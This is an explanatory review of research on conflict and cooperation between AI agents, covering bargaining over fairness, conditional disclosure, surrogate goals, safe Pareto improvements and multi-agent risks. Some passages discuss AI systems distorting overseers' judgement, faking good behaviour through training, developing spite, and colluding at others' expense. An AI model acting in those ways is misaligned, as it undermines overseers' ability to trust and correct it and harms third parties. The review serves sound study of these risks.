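| **First agent: sum only** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **First agent: inequity-averse only** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **First agent: both** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the first agent accepts only the sum and the second only the inequity-averse function, the score is 0.12. It rises to 0.69 if only the second agent accepts both functions, and to 0.91 if only the first does. But if the agents swap functions, they score 0.92 even though each accepts only one.

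Incompatible functions therefore do not always lead to conflict. This may be because the first agent gains more from the Cooperation coin. If it insists on the sum, it punishes a partner that takes Disagreement coins. If it cares about equality and its partner about the sum, it would tolerate those coins, but the partner does not try to take them. In the concert game, such mutual generosity fails because each friend goes to the other's favourite concert and they miss each other.

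### How flexibility invites exploitation

In the March draft, Stastny and colleagues let agents announce which welfare functions they accept before playing the concert game. If the lists overlap, the agents draw a function at random from the overlap. Otherwise, each agent uses a default policy, and they go to different concerts.

| | Column accepts sum only | Column accepts inequity-averse only | Column accepts both |
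|---|---|---|---|
| **Row accepts sum only** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row accepts inequity-averse only** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Row accepts both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents accept both functions, the row agent averages 3 and the column agent 1.5. The row agent can raise its payoff to 4 by accepting only the sum, which lowers the column agent's payoff by half a point. The column agent can raise its payoff to 2 by accepting only the inequity-averse function. If each agent accepts only the function it prefers, both get nothing.

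Deciding how flexible to be is therefore a game of Chicken, in which insisting on one function is the equivalent of driving straight on. The incentive to commit first, which had worried Clifton and Kokotajlo, reappears at an earlier stage, when companies decide what their agents will accept. Pure coordination games don't create this incentive, because a player that accepts either meeting place loses nothing.

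In the final paper, Stastny and colleagues note that adding functions to an agent's set can make both sides better off and leaves neither worse off. This is true if the partner follows a single function, but it does not hold in the table above when the partner is also flexible. If the row agent then switches from accepting only the sum to accepting both functions, its payoff falls from 4 to 3.

The paper's appendix argues that the trade-off does not depend on this particular algorithm. In the concert game, always going to Bach is an equilibrium only if the column agent gets no more than 1 by holding out for Stravinsky. If the row agent gives way to a determined partner, the column agent has a reason to hold out, because it would get 2. The row agent can remove that reason only by refusing to give way, but then it fails to cooperate with partners that sincerely follow the other rule. Communication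 does not remove this conflict, although it may help agents that are willing to compromise find each other.

Melting Pot shows how a benchmark can fail to measure this drawback. According to Agapiou and colleagues, some background agents in its repeated version of Bach or Stravinsky stubbornly pick one composer, while others take turns or imperfectly copy their partner. A tested agent does well against a stubborn partner by recognising the stubbornness and giving way. But the background agents have finished learning, so none of them can discover that stubbornness leads to better results.

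### Limits of the experiments

The experiments support only the narrow claim that some methods that produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game fail in games with several competing standards of fairness. The concert game offers two choices, and even the larger environment has only two players on a small grid. Stastny and colleagues wrote the welfare functions and the switching procedure by hand. They did not measure how often real companies would choose incompatible standards, and in the draft they describe the evidence about which standards people prefer as inconclusive.

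The agents also knew each other's rewards. If they had not, they would have faced Fearon's problem of private information, in which an agent can misreport its preferences to get a better deal. If the column player in the concert game claimed that Stravinsky was worth 4 points to it instead of 2, the sums would appear to be 5 for Bach and 6 for Stravinsky, and an honest partner that maximised the sum would agree to Stravinsky every time. A flexible agent would then need to detect false claims as well as recognise different principles.

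Even agents that share a welfare function may disagree about what happens if talks fail. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that designers usually leave this fallback payoff implicit. Under the Nash rule with fallback payoffs of 0, the friends go to Bach half the time. If the row player could get 1 point by staying at home, the rule would maximise (1 + 2p)(2 − p), and they would go to Bach three-quarters of the time. Two agents that both follow the Nash rule could therefore make incompatible demands if they assume different fallback payoffs.

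Stastny and colleagues acknowledged that some disagreements are about beliefs rather than welfare functions, as when two states both expect to win a war. They suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use, instead of choosing from a list their designers wrote.

Designers could also try to agree before they deploy anything. The draft discusses this option but describes full coordination between developers of complex systems as doubtful, and calls for ways to get most of the benefit from limited communication. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposed governance work to make developers more aware of the problem and help them reach agreements, perhaps to build a joint system. Such talks may be easier than bargaining between deployed agents, because people can take their time and consult others. But a developer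 that expects to be in the row player's position still has a reason to argue for the sum.

### Later work on adapting to partners

Two papers in 2022 examined what an agent can learn about a partner during repeated play. One of them, *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proves that in some repeated games no learning strategy can reliably come to cooperate with every adaptive partner. Agents therefore need some assumption about whom they will meet, such as the list of welfare functions in amTFT(W).

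DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022) addressed exploitation directly in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*. Their algorithm, LAFF, chooses among several sub-algorithms, each the best response to one class of opponent. If it finds evidence that the opponent is exploiting it, it switches to a policy that enforces a "fair" solution. This is meant to leave opponents no incentive to hold LAFF below its fair payoff. It is a more principled defence than picking welfare functions at random, but someone still has to define the fair payoff, and two agents with different definitions could each conclude that the other is exploiting them.

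Researchers who build negotiating agents use more than one standard to judge outcomes. For *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), researchers trained over 100 agents and selected several to play against 129 people. They chose the "most cooperative" agent by total welfare and the "fairest" by how little inequality it produced, and these were different agents. This makes it more plausible that two capable teams could deploy agents with different standards, though the study did not test what happens when such agents play each other.

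### Language models in coordination games

Language models learn conventions from human writing, so separately trained models might share ideas of fairness that LOLA agents lack. Riché and Clifton, who had co-written the 2021 paper, soon began to study such models. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) tested how language models divide money, respond to unfair offers, punish people who break agreements, and act in the Prisoner's Dilemma. None of these scenarios was an asymmetric bargaining problem. Even simple games were hard to turn into stories with the right incentives. In the worst case, judges accepted 85 per cent of the Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios that they should have rejected.

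Early results with language models resembled the contrast in the 2021 paper. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-4 on "Battle of the Sexes", the older name for Bach or Stravinsky. People who play it repeatedly often take turns. GPT-4 mostly chose its own preferred option, occasionally chose its partner's, and did poorly with a partner that took turns. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models as surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but adds that "in coordination games the picture reverses".

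A larger comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models on 38 games and found almost the opposite. Coordination rates ranged only from 62 to 85 per cent, while cooperation rates, measured mainly in Prisoner's Dilemmas and public goods games, ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. This does not refute the 2021 result, because Stastny and colleagues used agents designed to cooperate in social dilemmas, and these language models may not have been trained to do so. Affonso's coordination category also combines Battle of the Sexes with easier games such as Stag Hunt, and only 16 of the 25 models played against one another.

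*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 141 Battle of the Sexes scenarios and reported the results separately. The same model chose for both players, without communication between them. The two players chose the same option in 47 per cent of cases, slightly below the 50 per cent expected if each had chosen at random. Rates for individual models ranged from 23 to 68 per cent. A model that favours its own side's option in both roles will choose a different option in each, so even identical values do not guarantee coordination.

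But all the games in GT-HarmBench are symmetric. Cobben and colleagues found that the same outcomes were best by the sum of the payoffs, the lower payoff and the Nash product in 90 per cent of scenarios, and in every scenario outside Chicken. So the models they tested failed to coordinate in games where these standards of fairness agreed, which is a different failure from normative disagreement.

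Models that do share a convention face another difficulty when their needs differ. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) describes negotiations in which language-model agents divide resources for projects with different requirements. Both agents asked for the same amount of a shared resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and nearly half of those rounds had suboptimal outcomes. The agents often defaulted to equal shares instead of finding out what each side needed. An equal split can prevent a dispute over which welfare function to use, but it may leave both sides worse off than an unequal one would.

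## 2021 to 2023: why capable agents might still fight

When a war breaks out or someone carries out a threat, every party usually ends up worse off than under some deal they could have made. One might expect AI systems far more capable than people to find that deal, in which case nobody would need to study conflict between them in advance. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of three posts on the Alignment Forum, responded to this objection. The posts deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with capabilities as broad as a person's. Research aimed specifically at conflict changes the outcome, they argued, only if two conditions hold:

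- AGIs would sometimes fight even though fighting destroys things of value.
- Aligning AI systems with their overseers is either not enough to prevent such fights or not necessary for reducing them.

If the second condition failed, alignment research would already do everything that conflict research could do.

### When capability is not enough

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the second post, the three researchers listed the causes of costly conflict between rational agents. They started from Fearon's private information and commitment problems. AGIs might overcome both, for example by letting others inspect copies of them, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. But there are three reasons why this might not happen:

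- **Strategic pressure.** Making a system more transparent may take time, and a system that stops to do so may fall behind a rival.
- **The order in which abilities arrive.** AI systems may be able to start a destructive war well before they can redesign themselves or understand one another's inner workings.
- **Limits on computation.** The only way to learn how willing a complex civilisation is to fight may be to run expensive simulations of it.

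The first two reasons apply mainly to a period when several AI systems are becoming powerful at once. Even if both hold, AI systems could still cooperate very well later, unless a war has ruined things by then.

A third cause of conflict, miscoordination, can remain even if agents can prove anything they like to each other. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 points, and each must fix its policy before it sees the other's. One policy is to insist on 60. The other is to ask for 50 but settle for 40 if the other agent insists on 60. If both insist, they fight and get nothing. An agent that thinks the other is 90 per cent likely to be flexible expects 0.9 × 60 = 54 points from insisting and 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 40 = 49 from flexibility. If both agents believe this, both insist and they fight, even though each reasoned correctly from its mistaken belief.

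Agents could reduce this risk with back-up commitments. If their first demands clash, they try a second bargaining procedure, and if that fails, a third. This helps only if the procedures themselves are compatible.

Some agents may also have preferences that make conflict more likely. In the earlier example of two states disputing a territory worth 100, both preferred peace if A got between 40 and 80. Now suppose each state counts every point the other loses as half a point gained. A will then accept no less than 53, and B will concede no more than 67. The range of acceptable bargains shrinks from 40 points to about 13, which leaves much less room for error.

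Clifton and colleagues pointed out that training can favour such spite even if nobody designs it. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can improve its position by harming the others. DeepMind's researchers had built envy into their agents on purpose, which meant they could see and remove it.

The obvious remedies may also backfire. Clifton had warned in the agenda that more credible commitments could encourage threats. Clifton and colleagues added that this could increase total losses from conflict, even if perfect commitment and disclosure would eliminate the problem.

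### When alignment is not enough

An aligned AI system should consult its overseers before doing anything irreversible, such as starting a war. Clifton and colleagues described several ways this safeguard could fail. Developers may have already chosen a design that cannot make credible commitments. A system may unintentionally distort its overseers' judgement while advising them. A catastrophe could cut the system off from its overseers, leaving it to act on a mistaken idea of what they wanted.

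Aligned AI assistants might be able to research conflict much faster than people can now, which is a reason to postpone that research. The three researchers partly accepted this argument. They recommended postponing the questions that can wait and working out how overseers should use such assistants, so that an early decision about bargaining does not lock in a disaster.

If alignment fails, detailed advice about bargaining will probably have little effect on the system, but cruder changes to its training might still affect it. If developers train two systems side by side and repeatedly keep whichever earns more reward, each system can survive by lowering the other's reward. Developers can remove this pressure towards spite by no longer selecting this way, without having to predict exactly what goals the systems are acquiring. The argument depends on the systems not yet faking good behaviour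 to get through training.

These arguments show that highly capable agents could still fight, but not how likely they are to do so. Clifton and colleagues expected most disagreement about conflict research to be about such probabilities, and called their own conclusions tentative.

### Revealing information on condition

Agents with private information could avoid some wars by disclosing it, but disclosure can be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023; first released in April 2022) showed how agents could disclose information only to those who have committed not to misuse it.

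The paper's main example is a war between two countries. Here it is with invented numbers. The territory is worth 100, and fighting costs each country 20. Country 2's army is strong with probability 0.2 and weak otherwise, and only Country 2 knows which. A strong army would win with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.4. On average, war gives:

| | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
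| **Country 2 is strong** | 0 | 60 |
| **Country 2 is weak** | 40 | 20 |

Country 1 makes a single offer. If it offers 60, Country 2 accepts whether it is strong or weak, and Country 1 keeps 40. If it offers 20, a weak Country 2 accepts and Country 1 keeps 80, but a strong Country 2 fights and Country 1 gets 0 on average. The low offer is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64 on average, which is more than 40. Country 1 therefore makes the low offer, which leads to war one time in five.

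A strong Country 2 could let inspectors in to prove its strength. But it also has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 will not attack at random, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors would discover the location, and Country 1 could then offer 60, which is no better for Country 2 than war, and attack the weak point as well. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out.

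DiGiovanni and Clifton gave each player a commitment device, a rule whose output depends on the devices that the others submit. In the two-player case, the device works as follows:

1. If the other player has submitted the agreed device, disclose all private information to it and carry out the agreed action.
2. If the other player has submitted anything else, disclose nothing and punish it.

Suppose the countries agree that Country 1 will leave the weak point alone and that Country 2 will get 65 if it is strong and 25 if it is weak. Either way, Country 2 gets 5 more than it otherwise would. Country 1 gets an average of 0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 75 = 67, up from 64 without the agreement. A weak Country 2 can't pretend to be strong to get the 65, because the disclosure includes proof.

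#### What the theorem requires

DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least as much as it could expect while the others were punishing it. Let tⱼ be what player j privately knows, and let xⱼ(tⱼ) be its expected payoff under the agreement. The condition is

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max over aⱼ of E[ uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ) ] for every tⱼ.

Here t is everyone's private information, aⱼ is whatever player j might do instead, and τ is the harshest punishment the others can impose. E is the average over what player j doesn't know about the others. A player that submits a different device gets at most the amount on the right, so it has no reason to switch. The result is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium for players who are uncertain about one another's private information.

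Earlier results of this kind also required that no player would gain by lying about its private information. This requirement rules out many efficient agreements. The agreement between the two countries would fail it, since a weak Country 2 would claim to be strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton could drop this requirement because they assumed that players can verify what the others disclose.

The theorem depends much on that assumption. It also requires that players can read one another's devices, that the devices control what the players do, and that all players start from the same beliefs about what the others might know. If the agreement involves chance, they also need a source of randomness they all trust. The theorem shows only that an efficient equilibrium exists. There are usually many, and if each country's device specifies a different "fair" division, both devices punish. DiGiovanni and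 Clifton cited Stastny and colleagues' work on this problem.

#### A version with programs

A device that recognises only exact copies of itself is as brittle as Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapted a program from Caspar Oesterheld's work on program games. With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. Without the unconditional case, two such programs would simulate each other forever.

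In the new program, "cooperating" means disclosing information and carrying out the agreement. With more than two players, the simulations multiply at every level, so the programs use a shared random signal to decide together when to stop. A cheat can sometimes exploit the unconditional case, but gains at most

δ = u_max × [ 1/(1 − ε)² − 1 ],

where u_max is the largest payoff available. With ε = 0.01 and a largest payoff of 100, this is about 2 points.

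A player's source code may contain the information it wants to keep private, so DiGiovanni and Clifton suggested that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's code and report only what their devices allow, and the box deletes its contents if any copy tries to send out more. The agents would still have to prove that the code in the box is the code they run. Neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could meet these requirements, so DiGiovanni and Clifton presented their model as an ideal standard. Separately trained neural networks might be unable to understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated beforehand.

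### Surrogate goals

Conditional disclosure is meant to prevent conflict, and surrogate goals to make it less harmful if it happens anyway. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work at CLR in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently had a similar idea.

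In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann suggested that an agent should add a "meaningless" goal to its existing ones. For example, its overseers might build it to object to simulations of clouds as strongly as it objects to suffering. Ideally, a threatener would then threaten to simulate clouds instead of causing suffering. If the agent refused to give in, carrying out the threat would not add any suffering.

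In the threat game from Clifton's agenda, suppose the target sends a representative that visibly treats the surrogate as equally important, and that carrying out a threat against the surrogate costs the threatener 1.9 instead of 2:

| | Threat against the original goal: threatener, target | Threat against the surrogate: threatener, target |
|---|---|---|
| **Representative gives in** | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
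| **Representative refuses, and the threatener carries out the threat** | −2, −10 | −1.9, 0 |

The threatener prefers to threaten the surrogate because doing so takes slightly fewer resources. If the representative gives in 60 per cent of the time, the target's average loss falls from 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 to 0.6 × 5 = 3. The target still loses 5 whenever its representative gives in, so the surrogate does not prevent successful extortion.

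#### Difficulties with surrogate goals

**Credibility.** The target now loses nothing when the threatener carries out a threat against the surrogate goal, so it would like its representative to refuse every time. A threatener that suspects this will threaten the original goal instead. The surrogate goal works only if the representative gives in to threats against it as readily as to threats against the original goal, and if the threatener can verify this. People would struggle to convince anyone that they cared so much about simulated clouds, but an AI system that can reveal its code might succeed.

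**Repeated substitution.** A representative that really cares about the surrogate has the same reason to protect it as the target had to protect its original goal. It might therefore adopt a second surrogate, and then a third. A threatener who expects this has less reason to think that threatening the first will have any effect. The representative's designers would have to stop it from adopting further surrogates, or persuade the threatener that it won't.

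**Incentives to threaten.** A threatener that has to follow through gains from making a threat if the representative's probability of giving in is above 2/7 (about 29 per cent) with the original goal, or above 1.9/6.9 (about 28 per cent) with the surrogate. The surrogate therefore makes threats slightly more attractive. Baumann wanted surrogate goals to leave the threatener's incentives unchanged, a requirement he called threatener-neutrality.

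This requirement is hard to meet when the threatener has private information. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) modelled a threatener that alone knows how much it would lose from making each threat, for example in reputation. If it might lose only 1.5 by threatening the original goal, a surrogate that it would lose 1.9 by threatening might fail to attract the threat. The target could choose a surrogate that lowers this loss to 1.4, but the threatener would then gain from a threat even if the representative were only 22 per cent likely to give in. A target that makes the surrogate attractive enough to reliably draw threats away from the original goal may therefore receive more threats, and lose more by giving in to them.

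### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalised the idea beyond threats. In their setting, each player sends a representative to play a game for them. By default, each player tells its representative to play as well as it can. The players can instead agree to forbid some strategies and to have the representatives value outcomes differently from the players.

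Let Π(G) be the outcome that the representatives reach in the original game G, and Π(G′) the outcome they reach under the new instructions. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if

uᵢ(Π(G′)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(G)) for every player i, with certainty.

The payoffs uᵢ are the players' own, not the ones they tell their representatives to pursue. The improvement is safe because it holds "with certainty". Unlike an ordinary bargain, it cannot leave a player worse off than they would have been without it.

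For example, two players send drivers to a game of Chicken with Clifton's payoffs. The drivers can use real cars or bumper cars. A driver in a real car always beats one in a bumper car, so by default both choose real cars. The players agree to allow only bumper cars and tell the drivers to treat a bumper-car crash as if it were a real one:

| | Real cars | Bumper cars, as the drivers value them | Bumper cars, as the players value them |
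|---|---|---|---|
| **Both swerve** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Only the first swerves** | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Only the second swerves** | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| **Both drive on** | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | −2, −2 |

The drivers face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have crashed in real cars, they crash in bumper cars and each player loses 2 instead of 10; otherwise, the outcome is the same. Both players can accept this even if each expects its own driver to win, whereas they could not both accept an agreement to swerve.

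The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, such as a bumper car when real cars are allowed. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the strategies and the scale of the payoffs. This would fail if drivers in bumper cars became reckless despite their instructions, which is the credibility problem again.

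#### Whether rational players would agree

Oesterheld and Conitzer's players don't need beliefs about what their representatives would do. A player with such beliefs might see an advantage in refusing to make conflict less harmful, since the other side has more to fear from a more harmful conflict. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé studied players with these beliefs in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024).

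In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, players submit programs that can read each other. Each program has a default way of playing, but if two programs' defaults would lead to a wasteful outcome, they can "renegotiate" and replace it with one that is better for both. DiGiovanni and colleagues showed that a player always prefers a program that can renegotiate, under fairly mild conditions on the player's beliefs. The conditions exclude a player who expects the other program to make tougher demands on partners willing to renegotiate.

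The players also don't have to agree in advance on a particular improvement. Each is willing to renegotiate at least as far as the lowest payoff it could get in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In Clifton's version of Chicken, that payoff is −1, which a driver gets by swerving alone, so each player is guaranteed at least −1 instead of −10.

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this. The game of Chicken suggests why. If each driver got 0 when neither swerved, a driver who expected the other to drive on would do better to drive on too, since swerving would give −1. Softening conflict any further would therefore give the other side a reason to be stubborn. This makes the case for safe Pareto improvements stronger but more modest, because rational players have reason to adopt some protection against the worst outcomes but may still fail to reach a good one.

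#### Promises that others can check

Reading source code is a demanding requirement. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) looked for safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises others can check just by watching the game, such as a promise not to use a certain strategy.

A year later, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, added payments. Their players first play a "token game", in which they might write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper. The papers have no effect in themselves, but the players have committed to act in the real game according to what they wrote. In one example, the real game is Chicken with an extra option for the second player, to concede, which yields payoffs of 8 and 0:

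| | Real game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both dare** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only the first dares** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only the second dares** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes in the real game and the first pays it 3, so they get 5 and 3. Every payoff v in the real game becomes 0.5v + 2.5 in the token game. The strategic situation doesn't change, so the players should write on paper what they would have done in reality, and no outcome is worse for either of them. Neither has to pretend that a mild outcome is terrible, as the drivers in bumper cars do.

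Without the option to concede, payments alone cannot improve this game. Every outcome except a crash already has the highest possible total, 6, so no player's payoff there can rise without another's falling. Each player's payoffs of 5 and 1 must therefore stay the same. A rule that changes each payoff v to mv + b and leaves two different payoffs unchanged must leave all of them unchanged, so the loss from a crash stays at 9.

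The players can get around this by selling an outsider a contract that pays 24 if both write "dare". They commit to avoiding a real crash and use what they save to pay the outsider. If each writes "dare" with probability 1/6, as in the mixed equilibrium, the contract is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players split the price, and their average total rises from 5.33 to 6. They must keep the price secret until after the game so it does not affect how they play.

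Players may have several safe Pareto improvements to choose from and may disagree over which to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because money lets the players divide the gains in more ways. The players therefore face a bargaining problem again, but if they fail to agree, they only have to play the original game.

### Why theorems instead of simulations

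DeepMind's researchers could train the agents they wanted to study, but CLR's researchers studied agents that could prove what they knew, read each other's code and bind themselves to conditional promises. No such agents existed, and simulated ones would have had these abilities only because their designers had written them in. DiGiovanni and Clifton described their results as an upper bound on how well self-interested agents could cooperate.

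A theorem applies to every game that meets its assumptions, including games whose stakes no experiment could reproduce. It also narrows the possible causes of a conflict. If agents with private information fight even though an efficient agreement is available, at least one condition of the disclosure theorem does not hold, or the agents failed to coordinate on an equilibrium. Researchers can then ask whether the agents lacked proof, credible commitments or a common idea of fairness. DeepMind's results, by contrast, could depend on details of the training method, as the Melting Pot rankings had.

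However, these theorems don't show what learning agents would actually do. Nobody could have deduced from them that fighting would help save the harvest in DeepMind's commons model. DiGiovanni and Clifton thought their program could be built with neural networks, but left open how. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that agents may find it impractical to reveal their source code or commitment strategies, and that their commitments may be incompatible.

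Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper combines theorems with a simple experiment. They generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine strategies per player, and counted how many had a safe Pareto improvement. Payments made such improvements much more common in token games. The share of games with an improvement also rose, by between 11 and 53 per cent depending on the method, when they assumed more rational players who also reject any strategy that is always worse than some random mixture of others. However, random payoffs are a poor guide to real disputes, and the experiment did not include learning agents.

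## 2021 to 2026: shared funding, a shared list of risks and language-model agents

From 2021 one charity paid for research on both groups' questions, and people from both groups helped to run the charity. The groups already shared a venue, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In December 2020 Thore Graepel of DeepMind and Allan Dafoe opened the first Cooperative AI workshop there with a talk on a new paper by Dafoe and colleagues. CLR's researchers presented the joint study of disagreement over fairness at the 2021 workshop.

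### The Cooperative AI Foundation

The 2021 comment in *Nature* announced the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a charity that would support research on making advanced AI better at cooperating. Its first $15 million came from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The center is now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation* entry.

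In 2021 the Cooperative AI Foundation named five prospective trustees. Three of them, Dafoe, Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, had co-written the comment. The other two were Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly. The foundation later listed six trustees: Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Graepel, Jesse Clifton and Audrey Tang, who had been Taiwan's first digital minister.

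DeepMind employees held two of these six seats, and three more (Leibo, Hughes and Natasha Jaques) were among the seven advisers. Nobody on either list gave CLR as an affiliation. But Clifton had been CLR's executive director until January 2025 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025), and the foundation later listed him as a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, its founding donor.

### Which questions received money

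The Cooperative AI Foundation made its first major grant, of $500,000, to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Center on Emerging Risk Research promised the lab another $3 million. The lab aimed to develop a game theory suited to advanced AI agents, much as CLR had proposed in its 2020 agenda. Its head, Vincent Conitzer, wrote the first paper on safe Pareto improvements with Caspar Oesterheld, who had previously worked at CLR. The foundation also gave $200,000 to support Christian Schroeder de Witt, who worked mainly on multi-agent reinforcement learning and was joining the Oxford lab of Jakob Foerster, lead author of the LOLA paper.

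About 95 per cent of this first $3.7 million went to the Carnegie Mellon lab, which worked on theory. Most of that imbalance came from the donor's separate gift. The foundation divided its own $700,000 more evenly, giving $500,000 to the Carnegie Mellon lab and $200,000 to the work at Oxford.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's later spending does not clearly favour either group. The foundation organised contests based on DeepMind's Melting Pot and on Concordia, a platform for simulations with language models. It funded Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop measures of how good AI systems are at coercion, and gave $213,707 to a Harvard project on AI for humanitarian crisis negotiation. It also funded experiments at CLR on whether training in games of pure conflict makes models spiteful, which were still unpublished in 2025. In March 2026 it hosted a seminar on safe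 Pareto improvements by Nathaniel Sauerberg, a former CLR fellow who had also visited the Carnegie Mellon lab.

The foundation's stated criteria include what it calls differential progress, meaning that research should improve skills that reliably help everyone more than it improves skills that an agent could also use to deceive or threaten. Both groups had raised this concern in 2020. The criterion is hard to apply to research on commitment, because the ability to make commitments supports both agreements and threats. Hatz's project starts from the same difficulty.

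### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The foundation also brought the groups together to write a common list of dangers. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had 44 authors, including Clifton, Leibo, Hughes, Oesterheld and Foerster. They divided failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate:

| Failure | What the agents want | What people want from them | What goes wrong |
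|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | the same outcome | cooperation | they choose incompatible strategies |
| Conflict | partly different outcomes | cooperation | they miss an outcome that would be better for at least one of them and worse for none |
| Collusion | the same or partly different outcomes | competition | they cooperate at somebody else's expense |

To show miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 to follow different driving rules. When an emergency vehicle approached from behind, one moved right, as drivers do in the United States, and the other moved left, following an Indian convention. These models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Both models had the goal of letting the vehicle through, so the conflicting conventions were enough to cause the failure.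 But because the researchers trained these conventions into the models, the experiment does not show how often models would pick up incompatible ones on their own.

Both research programmes usually try to help agents cooperate, but with collusion the goal is to prevent cooperation. Suppose two petrol stations play the Prisoner's Dilemma with DeepMind's payoffs, where cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting the rival. If their pricing algorithms learn tit-for-tat, each station earns 3 points a round instead of 1, at drivers' expense. After German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms in 2017, margins rose by 28 per cent in places where only two stations competed. Hammond and colleagues presented collusion as an addition to the earlier agendas, although Dafoe and colleagues had briefly discussed it in 2020.

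#### What counts as conflict

Hammond and colleagues used "conflict" for any outcome that is not Pareto-optimal when the agents' interests partly differ. The word therefore covers a war, an exhausted fishery, and two friends who go to different concerts because each holds out for a favourite composer. Clifton and colleagues had called failures like the concert example "miscoordination" in 2022, so the two texts use the same word for different problems.

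The definition fits extortion less well. In the threat game from Clifton's agenda, if the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 points and the threatener loses 2, so both would have been better off without it. But a successful threat moves 5 points from the target to the threatener, which is the threatener's best possible outcome. This outcome is Pareto-optimal, so it does not count as conflict under the definition, even though the report lists extortion as an example.

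The definition also depends only on the agents' own objectives. If a threatener harms beings who are not players, as in the cases that worried CLR most, those beings' suffering does not affect whether the outcome is Pareto-optimal. Hammond and colleagues chose concrete examples "at a more modest scale" than the catastrophes in some earlier work. This probably made the list useful to more people, but it made CLR's particular reason for studying conflict less prominent.

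#### Where the parts came from

Hammond and colleagues also described seven conditions that can lead to these failures, such as private information and difficulty making commitments. The names of the researchers who led each part make it possible to trace much of the list to earlier work:

| Part | Led by | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Clifton, Hughes and Leibo | DeepMind's social dilemmas and inequity-averse agents; CLR's work on extortion and competing ideas of fairness |
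| Commitment and trust | Oesterheld and Vojtěch Kovařík | Fearon and Powell's theories of war, program games, and commitment races |
| Miscoordination | Foerster | research on agents that meet unfamiliar partners, including Melting Pot |
| Collusion | Lewis Hammond | economists' studies of price-fixing |
| Emergent agency | Jan Kulveit | research on collective behaviour in nature and society |

Clifton also contributed to the parts on private information and on selection pressures, including how competition can favour harmful dispositions. CLR's researchers had written about both topics in 2022.

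"Emergent agency" means that a group of agents has abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. For example, one AI system might plan research, another might predict the properties of molecules, and a third might synthesise chemicals. Together they could produce a dangerous compound that none could produce alone. The report also covers errors that spread through networks of agents and attacks that no single agent could carry out. These subjects come more from security research and the study of complex systems than from either group's games.

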